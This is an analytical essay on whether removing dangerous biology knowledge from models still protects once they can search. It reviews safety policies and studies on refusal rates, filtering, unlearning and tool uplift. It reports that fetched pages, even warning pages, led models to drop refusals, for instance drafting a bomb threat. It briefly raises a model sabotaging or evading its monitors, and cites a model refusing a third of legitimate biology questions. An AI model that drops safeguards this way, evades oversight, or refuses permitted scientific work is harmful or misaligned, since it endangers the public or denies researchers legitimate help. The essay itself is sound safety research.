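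Wei objected to filtering because it would make models less useful to life scientists, but screening can also do this. In an earlier part of Mahato's study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 per cent of legitimate biology questions from a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusal. Wybitul, by contrast, cites a false-refusal rate of about 0.5 per cent for Constitutional Classifiers. The two rates come from different systems and different questions, but they are compatible. If only 0.85 per cent of all queries concern pathogens, a system could refuse a third of them and still affect less than 0.3 per cent of its traffic. A company can therefore report a very low rate of false refusals even when virologists find its model close to useless.

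There is less evidence about how well hosts catch real misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, a news report on the site of the Florida radio station WDBO, reports that the company said it had stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This is at least a sign that hosting lets a company see misuse and act on it, but it is the company's own account, and a host can count only the attempts it notices.

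### Search can weaken refusals

Several experiments suggest that search makes models refuse harmful requests less often, which makes screening queries and pages more important. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary, safety-trained models when answering alone, searching Wikipedia and searching the web. They also tested instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and before answering. These are the refusal rates, in per cent, on one of their two sets of harmful requests.

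| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| LLaMA | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 |
| Gemma | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 |

Every model refused less often when it could search. The drop was considerable, but search didn't eliminate refusals. The safety instructions reversed most of the drop in LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini but had no effect on the other two. The margins of error are 6 to 12 points either way, so the exact ranking means little. According to the paper's summary, safety-trained models with search often behave more unsafely than models whose refusals have been disabled. The results on refusals of harmful requests don't support this, because the disabled versions refused less often than the searching ones in every case.

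These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and adding a search tool also changes the instructions and software around a model. To separate some of these effects, Nawal and colleagues gave eight open models the same page in different ways and scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help). The average was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself in response to a harmful request. It fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request only in the next message. Nawal and colleagues think a model that has started a task by fetching a page is less likely to refuse to finish it. A host could separate the two steps to make answers less harmful, although the average would still be well above 1.80.

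Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average score to 2.25, whereas pages on unrelated subjects left it at 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed draft when given a page of emergency advice for fire wardens. The page contained no threat to copy, so the draft must have come from what the model already knew. The researchers found that the harmful details in other answers based on warning pages were often missing from those pages too. When they masked the subject's key terms on the page, the model went back to refusing.

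This finding gives defenders of removal an argument that they don't seem to have made. In these experiments, the page often contained nothing dangerous but led the model to release dangerous details it already knew, whereas the usual worry about search is that the page supplies what the model lacks. A model that had never learned those details couldn't release them, however relevant the page. Blocking dangerous pages wouldn't prevent the release, because a harmless page on the right topic, such as a safety notice, is enough, and a developer can hardly block every such page on the web.

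The inference has not yet been demonstrated. None of the eight models had had a subject removed, and writing a threat takes no specialist knowledge, unlike writing a laboratory protocol. Warning pages also had a much smaller effect on some of the commercial models, raising the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude by less than a tenth of a point. Finding out how much filtering helps here would require repeating the experiment with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, and with technical questions.

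### No host, no limits

The argument for removal is most urgent for open-weight models, but the methods for limiting look-ups work only for hosted ones, because anyone running an open-weight model or stolen weights can connect their own search tool. For users who do this, T′ equals T, and the 45 in the invented example goes back to 68.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have to test them with unrestricted tools and assume that users will retrain them. OpenAI did something close to this before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that the company had filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology, reusing its filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make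 gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats while it could browse the web. Even then, it scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be under its threshold for high capability.

This is a rare case of a model with some filtering passing the harder test, with both tools and retraining. But it doesn't show that the model passed because of the filtering. The researchers compared gpt-oss with other models, and it may have stayed below o3 because it was less capable in general. Open-weight models have also improved a lot since then, and each new one has to pass the same test.

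In the autumn 2026 post withdrawing his footnote, O'Brien writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models become more capable, and that he worries companies are treating it as a complete solution. He also thinks *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic and should have emphasized the limits of filtering more.

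## What the thresholds measure: the model alone or the model with its tools

People on both sides of this argument talk about keeping a model below a threshold, but they don't always mean the same test. If the threshold applies to the model alone, a good filter might be enough to keep the model below it. If it applies to what a person can achieve with the model, everything the model can look up counts too. The main safety policies mostly support the second reading, because they focus on how much a model helps people do harm. They are less consistent about whether testers have to give the model tools.

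### Thresholds in the written policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. A model crosses the second, which covers new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates, working on something at least as harmful as COVID-19. The thresholds are known as CB-1 and CB-2, though the policy doesn't use those labels. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, calls the second one CB-2. Anthropic reworded that threshold in May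 2026.

Both thresholds concern what people could do with the model's help, not what the model has memorised. For the second, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because this comparison is fixed, the threshold becomes harder to stay under as models improve. If a filtered model helps a team by finding and combining public pages better than any 2023 model could, that help counts, even if every page was already online in 2023.

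Anthropic's current policy has no rule about testing with tools. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of a model's weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. An argument about a product that includes web search still has to cover that search, and an argument about theft has to allow for whatever tools the thief connects.

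Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more explicit about elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model in a test). To keep a model under its lighter safeguards, Anthropic had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful enough results from the model. It had to test versions without refusal training, because an attacker might use a jailbreak or steal the weights. It also had to consider what an attacker could gain from expert prompting, further training and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through many steps and call tools). At a minimum, it had to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

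The other main frameworks also cover the help a model gives in the real world. The table shows the versions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union published in 2025, alongside Anthropic's old and new policies.

| Framework | What matters in biology and chemistry | Rule on tools and strong prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Testers must consider scaffolding, further training and expert prompting, and train the model to use tools |
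| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same help, for weapons that could be catastrophic; separately, replacing rare experts | No specific rule; the developer must argue that its products and weights are safe |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Testers should use the best available scaffolding and a model that almost never refuses |
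| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Help to people with low or moderate resources that adds to the expected severe harm | The company aims to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Making attacks significantly easier or more damaging; each developer sets its own risk levels | Elicitation must be state of the art and match what realistic attackers could do, including with tools |

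Unlike the company policies, the EU code sets no common threshold. Developers who sign it define their own risk levels, mainly in terms of capability, and the code governs how they test. It also lists access to tools as a factor that can make a model riskier. OpenAI goes further by including tools in its higher threshold, called Critical. A model can reach Critical if someone could connect it to tools and equipment and have it make a biological threat without human intervention, so a test of the model alone would miss that ability.

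A written rule doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low (Anthropic, 2026). Building a good research agent is much harder than using these techniques, so a company can easily fall short of the "best available" standard without meaning to.

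These policies are also aimed more at long projects than at single facts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that most of the danger the company sees comes from help with slow processes that require repeated exchanges with the model. Anthropic did not design its new safeguards to stop people from getting single pieces of commonly available information. Its shorter announcement adds that the safeguards target help with whole processes beyond what people can already do without language models. A filtered model could therefore do badly on a test of facts like WMDP and still guide somebody through a long project, if it could look up the facts when needed.

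### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, version 2.2 of its policy applied. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), was "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

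In a footnote to its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic gives the threshold with "or" instead of "and", as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" the weapons. A model could meet that version by helping with only one stage. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte, who spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. The model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Such a model is closer to meeting the threshold worded with "or" than the one worded with "and".

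Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports safety tests of Opus 4, shows that the company gave the model tools in most of its biology tests. It provided search and research tools for knowledge questions, and specialist software for longer tasks. Where it could, it tested a version without refusal training. However, Anthropic ran four tests of laboratory skills without search or biology software. Opus 4 matched or beat the human comparison on three but did much worse on the fourth, which tested how well it interpreted figures. Anthropic would have counted this threshold as reached only if the model did well on all four, so the poor score kept it below. A result like this is weak evidence of safety, because the model might have done better with tools.

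The test closest to the threshold's wording was a trial with people. Anthropic's contractors recruited participants and put them in groups of 8 to 10, who had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, including its extended reasoning and Research tool. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

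| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Before making its decision, Anthropic judged that an increase of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an increase of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's increase was 2.53 times, which Anthropic considered too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

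That was a sensible reading of a small trial. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same Opus score would have been almost 2.9 times the control score, and a difference of three points is well within the margins Anthropic reports. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5, because with the control group at 25 per cent, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. But the scores may also overstate the danger. Every participant made at least one critical error, and Anthropic warns that written plans are a much weaker guide to real danger than they may seem, since a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

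The trial compared what people could do using the internet and a model with tools to what they could do using the internet alone, which is the right comparison for the question of removal. (Larger randomised trials with novices have since used similar comparisons.) But none of the groups used Claude without its search tools, or a version with the dangerous knowledge removed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the tools or how much a filter would have prevented.

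Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on two long virology tasks that required many steps with tools. It treated a score below 50 per cent as grounds for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, and a score above 80 per cent as a sign that it had. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on the first task and 72 per cent on the second, substantially better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 33 questions about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 beat human experts on only 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below the mark of 27.

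Anthropic considers the grading of those 33 questions unreliable, so the comparison is rough. Still, the results suggest that Opus 4 came close to the threshold for reasons beyond knowing more dangerous facts than earlier models. Anthropic lists better tool use and better work on multi-step tasks among the improvements that worried it. Filtering weapons documents out of the training data would probably leave much of that skill in place, because a model can learn to plan, search and use software from harmless material.

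Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stronger safeguards as a precaution, and the weaker Sonnet 4 under the lighter ones. Sonnet 4's scores on the two virology tasks, 55 and 63.5 per cent, were too high to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic judged from the overall pattern of results that the model was below the threshold.

### The claim that Anthropic had filtered Opus 4

Another commenter on Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already filtered some material on these weapons out of Opus 4's training data to keep the model below CBRN-3. If so, Opus 4 would be the best-known case of a developer filtering a leading model's training data for this purpose and still failing to place the model safely under the threshold.

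The system card's section on training data doesn't settle whether the commenter is right. Anthropic writes that it cleaned and filtered the data in several ways, including removing duplicates and classifying documents, but doesn't say what the classification was for. That is consistent with both the commenter's claim and ordinary quality control. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, published three months after the release, shows that Anthropic's researchers could build a filter for such material. However, they tested it on models they had trained from scratch, so it isn't evidence about Opus 4.

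Companies seldom publish enough to check claims like this. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, told Fortune in August 2025 that large developers are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. The forum commenter may well have known something that Anthropic hadn't announced, but the claim is still unconfirmed.

Even if the commenter's account is true, it is weaker evidence about filtering than it first appears. The commenter described "some" filtering, which could mean anything from a short list of terms to a serious effort. Anthropic also found only that it couldn't show the model was far enough below the threshold, not that the model was above it. Under version 2.2, either finding led to the same safeguards. A filter could therefore have reduced the danger considerably without changing the decision, if the remaining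 ability or uncertainty was still too large.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, operate websites and run code. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the agent's system card that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice this kind of help.

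The two companies were classifying different things. Anthropic assigned safeguards to a model, which it had tested with tools because an attacker would have them. OpenAI was launching an agent whose tools were part of the product, so assessing the model without them would have given little information about what users were getting.

It is harder to say how much the tools contributed to the High classification. The agent's tools are a less likely explanation than a general improvement in OpenAI's models, both at biology and at using tools together. The agent was probably just the first release for which the company no longer felt able to rule out High. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in April, although o3 could already search the web and run code in ChatGPT. In June, before the agent's launch, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach High, and in August it gave the reasoning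 version of GPT-5 the same precautionary treatment.

### Which test fits which danger

For misuse by a member of the public, the test with tools is the right one. Anyone who might ask a model for help with a weapon almost certainly has internet access, and can paste documents into the prompt even if the developer switches off the model's search tool. Testing the model alone is still useful as an easy-to-run early warning, since a model that fails that test would also fail with tools.

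Tests of whether a model could help develop new kinds of weapon should also let it use tools, since a team developing such a weapon would have search engines. But the test problems should have no published solutions. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on short computational biology tasks meant to show whether it could analyse unfamiliar pathogens. Some of the tasks turned out to have answers in the scientific literature, so a model could score very well by finding or remembering them. Anthropic discounted those results, because looking up a published answer is not evidence that a model can produce an unpublished one.

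The case for testing the model alone is strongest when the danger comes from the model itself, for example if it worked against the company using it or evaded the people monitoring it. The commenter who made the claim about Opus 4 argued that these abilities depend on what a model can do without scaffolding. This argument has some merit, because a company that runs a model inside its own systems can restrict what the model looks up and read its queries. The greater worry may then be what the model can work out without looking anything up. Removing knowledge might be useful in that setting even if the model could recover it through an open search engine, because the company need not give it access to one.

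Anthropic's current policy accepts that a developer's argument about sabotage by AI systems may at first rely heavily on the limits of what its models can do. For the first weapons threshold, by contrast, it expects restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of misuse and protection against theft. But the sabotage threshold covers systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and many of these systems need tools to do their work. A model that writes a company's software has a terminal and can read the company's files, so testing it without them would miss some of the ways it could do damage. Testing a model without tools is suitable only when the model would have to act without them, or when the tools it has would not help it commit sabotage.

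## Can a model use information it never learned?

Once a model has a search tool, removing its knowledge of a subject helps only if the model is then much less able to use a page on that subject than an unaltered model would be. *Deep Ignorance* provides unusually clean evidence because O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, varying only the training data, and later gave both the same passages to read.

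### What the filtered models had lost

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion mixed web pages with scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions and instructions with good responses. For the two filtered models the paper concentrates on, the team filtered the first stage with the word list alone, which removed about one document in twelve. For the last stage, the team again used the word list alone for one model, removing 9.36 per cent of documents. For the other, it used the word list followed by the classifier, removing 4.96 per cent. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the others.

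The team first tested the models without any supplied text, using two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions. One was the set of 868 multiple-choice questions that are harder to guess. The other used a cloze format, which never shows the model the four options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

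| Score, per cent | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blind guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Filtering eliminated nearly all of the models' margin over guessing on cloze questions, but only half of it or slightly less on multiple-choice questions. So the claim that these models score at chance holds only for the cloze questions. Some of the remaining margin may come from skill at taking tests. The researchers also altered the models' activations directly to draw out better answers, which worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions.

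Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each. The gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model was also weak in biology. The team trained it only until it could answer about half of the full set of WMDP biology questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model of similar size, gets 72 per cent. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a current commercial model.

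O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for about 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of papers from the WMDP collection. This was over three times as many steps as in any earlier study they compared. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues don't expect the filtered models to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so a determined attacker could go further.

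The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with incorrect facts, and added the results to the last stage of training. This suppressed the models' knowledge of the subject no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. Since false text shouldn't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that it made the models more attentive to biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the tests. A small rise in one of these scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any biology.

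### The same questions with the answer on the page

In the most relevant experiment, the team had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts (short summaries) of papers on the removed subject. The team wanted questions that experts could answer from memory but other people could answer only with the abstract. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question and its options. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

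On the closed-book questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing. On the open-book questions, where all the models had the abstract, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so most of the difference that filtering had made disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues think the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both the abstract and what the model already knows. The result supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument that a prompt can supply what a model never learned.

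The result makes sense because leaving out documents deprives a model of facts but doesn't train it to mishandle the subject. The filtered models still learned English, a good deal of general science, and how to find the part of a text that answers a question. They could do this even though the filter was broad. Its list of 6,178 terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the models had probably missed plenty of ordinary biology too.

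It is less clear how much understanding the questions required. The team describes them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but it told Claude to write challenging, doctoral-level questions that need solid background knowledge. If Claude followed those instructions, the result is more worrying, because models with little background in the subject still did well. I would not rely on that reading, though the evidence that the questions were easy is indirect. The models were small and weak, and a model can often answer a multiple-choice question by picking the option whose wording best matches the passage. If the questions were that easy, the retained reduction may be higher on harder work.

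### Stopping a model from reading about a subject

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which is further training that preserves a model's activations on harmless text but redirects its activations on unwanted text, so that they point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The model then has trouble processing the unwanted subject, whether the information comes from its weights or from the prompt. Filtered models that also received circuit breaking did badly on the open-book questions, even though the prompt contained the answer.

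Filtering resists retraining fairly well, but the model can still use text about the subject when it is supplied. Circuit breaking interferes with this ability, but further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid it in unfiltered models. Using both methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but none of the tested defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

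The combination is more promising for a hosted model whose users can't retrain it. The team's version of circuit breaking trains a small set of additional weights, so a host might be able to leave them out for verified scientists. Circuit breaking may not work as well in a large commercial model, which may be much better at making sense of a passage despite the interference.

Ordinary unlearning can also make a model worse at using information in its prompt, which for some purposes is a defect. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for private and copyrighted material. A company may have to erase a customer's records from a model, for example, but the customer may still want to paste those records into a prompt and ask about them. The researchers trained two models on facts about fictitious authors, made them unlearn some of them by six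 existing methods, and then asked about those authors with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. On Gemma, the smaller model, unlearning reduced performance by between 15.5 and 100 per cent when the prompt included the fact, depending on the method. Models treated with RMU did worst, and some of their answers were strings of repeated syllables.

To correct this, Peng and colleagues add a term to the quantity that the unlearning method minimises. For RMU, the result is

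L = L_forget + α · L_retain + λ · L_context

L_context is the average of KL(p_treated(· | q, c) ‖ p_original(· | q, c)) over the forgotten questions *q*, each paired with a passage *c* that contains the answer. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and is zero when they are identical. Minimising L_context trains the treated model to answer as the original would when the passage is present. L_forget still penalises it for answering when the passage is absent, and λ sets the weight of L_context.

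The researchers tried this with RMU and two other methods. NPO trains a model away from its original answers, while UNDIAL trains it towards altered ones. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | No passage, usual method | No passage, context-aware | Passage supplied, usual method | Passage supplied, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
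| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With RMU, the new term restored almost all of the models' ability to use a supplied fact, but they remained almost completely unable to recall it. So, at least in a simple case like this, a developer can choose whether a model that has forgotten something will still understand a document about it. Peng and colleagues wanted to preserve that understanding, but for dangerous subjects a developer may want to remove it, and ordinary RMU seems to do so. However, Deeb and Roger's results suggest that retraining would recover much of what the model had lost.

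Understanding a sentence about an invented novelist also takes no specialist knowledge, and in the main test the supplied passage was the correct answer itself. Performance fell when Peng and colleagues put the answer in a longer, noisier paragraph or next to conflicting statements, but the context-aware models still did much better than the others. They didn't test questions that require several documents.

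### When examples in the prompt don't help

One result seems to contradict the finding that a prompt can replace lost knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put the model Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the chosen text. Accuracy on the text to be forgotten fell from 78.9 per cent to zero. Putting five examples of that text in the prompt raised accuracy to only 0.01 per cent, but retraining the model on the forgotten text restored it to 78.2 per cent.

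This test differed from the open-book one because the five examples weren't passages containing the answers. A bigger problem with using the result as evidence that unlearning can survive a helpful prompt is that the model was badly damaged. Xu and colleagues classify the result as catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the model also lost what it was supposed to keep. They report a wider range of scores for the same method at a slightly lower learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly each training step changes the weights.

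| Accuracy, per cent | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Text to forget | 78.9 | 9.1 |
| Text to keep | 65.5 | 6.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 73.1 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics problems | 39.6 | 0.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options, so 19.6 per cent is no better than guessing. A model that scores this low would probably fail to use five examples on any subject, including those nobody had tried to remove.

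Retraining on unrelated text provides further evidence of damage. When the model was retrained on as much unrelated text as it had been made to forget, its accuracy on the forgotten text rose from zero to 65.7 per cent. The unrelated text couldn't have taught the model the specific material it had lost, so the retraining must mostly have repaired abilities that were still there in some form, including the general ability to predict written text.

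A fairer test would use a model that had lost one subject but kept most of its other abilities. Xu and colleagues came closer to such a model with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent on the text to be forgotten, and from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent on the text to be kept. Retraining on unrelated text raised each score by only a few points. Giving this model passages that contain the answers would be much more informative than giving five examples to a model that can no longer do school mathematics.

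### From a supplied page to a working plan

In the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues chose the right abstract and put it in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. A model with a search tool has to know what to look for, find it and judge whether it is reliable. For most practical tasks, it must then combine several sources into a working plan. The team's models weren't suited to testing these steps because they hadn't been trained as chatbots or agents.

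A harmless example can show where missing knowledge might still limit a model that can search the web. Suppose a developer has filtered beekeeping out of a model's training data, and a user asks the model why their bees died over the winter and how to prevent it next year.

The model may not have learned that parasitic mites can kill a bee colony, so it wouldn't search for mites. But it can search for the user's question in ordinary words, and an introductory page will probably mention them. Filling the gap takes an extra search or two. The problem is more serious if the model doesn't detect the gap and answers without searching, attributing the colony's death to the cold. A user can make this less likely by telling the model to look things up first.

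To find the detailed pages, the model needs the right search terms. Specialists often use names that a beginner wouldn't think to search for, so the model has to learn them from simpler pages. This should be easy for a hobby with many beginners' guides, but harder for a subject with few introductions, or on a service whose host blocks them, unless the user already knows the terms.

The model may have to choose between the pages it finds. Suppose two beekeeping pages recommend different treatments, and one is out of date. A model trained on thousands of discussions among beekeepers might recognise the old advice immediately. The filtered model can compare dates and look for other sources, but only if it first detects a possible problem. Peng and colleagues' models had difficulty with conflicting statements, which suggests that judging sources is harder than reading a single correct passage,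 although the experiment didn't isolate the effect of missing background knowledge.

Missing knowledge could hurt a filtered model most when it has to combine sources. One page may describe a treatment for warm climates, and another a feeding schedule for a different kind of hive. Both may leave out whether the two work together, because each author expected readers to know. An unfiltered model may have learned this from passing mentions in many documents, which no single search would replace.

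Small weaknesses can also add up over a long task. If a plan needs ten correct decisions, a model that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time will get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per decision, that falls to about 35 per cent. A gap that looks negligible on single open-book questions could therefore matter a lot over a whole project. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it exaggerates the problem for a model that can check its own work.

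Background knowledge is written down too, so the filtered model could read a beekeeping textbook before it started. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models could answer most questions about an abstract they were given, but 300 million tokens of retraining didn't bring them level with the unfiltered model on WMDP. They could use individual facts immediately, but broad familiarity with the subject took much longer to acquire. This is only rough evidence of how much reading would help, because retraining is a different way of learning. A larger model would also get more out of each page, so the filtered model's disadvantage will probably shrink as models improve.

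Researchers could measure this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model four versions of the same harmless task. They could supply the right page, hide it among fifty others, provide only a search tool, or ask for a plan that draws on several pages. If the filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one when given the right page but did much worse on the plan, missing background knowledge would be an obstacle even with search. If it nearly matched the unfiltered model in all four versions, filtering would offer little protection against anyone who could connect the model to a search engine.

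## How much do tools raise dangerous capability in tests?

Most published measurements of what tools add come from models whose knowledge nobody has tried to remove, so they are only weak evidence of how much a filtered model could use tools to make up for what it lacks. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It gave 15 current models 30 protein-design tasks with harmful aims and scored each model's answers before and after the model used tools.

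In each task, the model sees the sequence of a protein and a goal, and proposes three small changes to the protein. Nobody has to make anything, because other laboratories had already measured the effects of 187,695 such changes and published the results. The researchers hide these measurements from the model and look up its proposals afterwards. They found about 84 per cent of the final proposals in the data and estimated the rest with software. The score for a proposal is

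z = (R − μ) / σ

R is the measured effect of the change, and higher values mean more danger. μ is the average effect of all measured changes to the same protein, and σ is their standard deviation. A model that chose changes at random would score about zero. The score covers single changes to single proteins, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about how a living organism would behave.

The tools were six specialist biology programs and databases that give evidence such as whether a change is likely to disrupt the protein's structure. None of them searches the web or returns the measured answer. Each model answered before using any tools, again after one round of tool evidence, and a final time after up to four rounds. In a separate run, the models could revise their answers over the same number of rounds without tools.

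| Condition | Average score, 15 models |
|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 0.359 |
| Up to four rounds, no tools | 0.371 |
| One round with tools | 0.407 |
| Up to four rounds with tools | 0.475 |

In total, the score rose by 0.116 standard deviations, from 0.359 to 0.475. If the measured effects followed a bell curve, a change with the lower score would be more dangerous than 64 per cent of the others, and one with the higher score more dangerous than 68 per cent. The share of proposals in the most dangerous tenth rose from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this a significant amplification of the risk, but the models reached three-quarters of their final score without tools.

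The average also depends heavily on one model. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 requests, and the average score of its few remaining answers rose from 0.287 to 0.754. Because every model has equal weight, these answers account for about a quarter of the total rise, which would be 0.091 without Fable 5. If refusals count as zero, the average rises from 0.249 to 0.317. However, the researchers set the models to low reasoning effort wherever they could, and tools may help more when a model can reason longer about their output.

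It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the tools' output or from the extra deliberation. Repeated revision seemed to add little in the run without tools, but individual models' scores changed by between −1.19 and +0.61, and Wang and colleagues consider that run too noisy to settle the question.

### When the tools measure the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues conclude that tools are much less useful when they don't measure the property the model is trying to change. In one task, one tool's readings were strongly negatively correlated with the laboratory results (−0.815), a second tool was nearly uninformative, and a third had no data. Two models' final designs were about 0.2 worse than their first attempts.

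The paper's own figures for this task don't support such a strong conclusion. Seven of the 11 models that answered did at least slightly better with the tools, and the average gain was 0.22, almost twice the gain across all tasks. A consistently misleading tool still gives useful information to a model that detects the problem. Each model gave at most three answers in each condition, so much of the difference could also be due to chance. It's safer to conclude that badly matched tools have unpredictable effects, and that some models rely on them too much.

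In 16 tasks, many models proposed the same changes, presumably because they had learned them from the literature. These common proposals scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for proposals that only one or two models made. After the models had used the tools, answers made up mostly of common changes scored 0.57, and answers made up of unusual ones scored 0.60. Tools may therefore replace some of what a model would otherwise remember, but this is weak evidence because the first comparison is between individual changes and the second is between whole answers.

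### Do tools help weaker models more?

Models that scored lower without tools tended to gain more from them (a correlation of −0.42 across the 15 models), but the individual scores fit this pattern less closely than the correlation suggests. On a straight line fitted to the published scores, a model that starts 0.10 lower gains about 0.05 more. If the same line applied to filtered models, tools would undo about half of the reduction from filtering.

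| Model | Without tools | After up to four rounds with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.226 | 0.302 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.247 | 0.313 | 0.066 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.195 |
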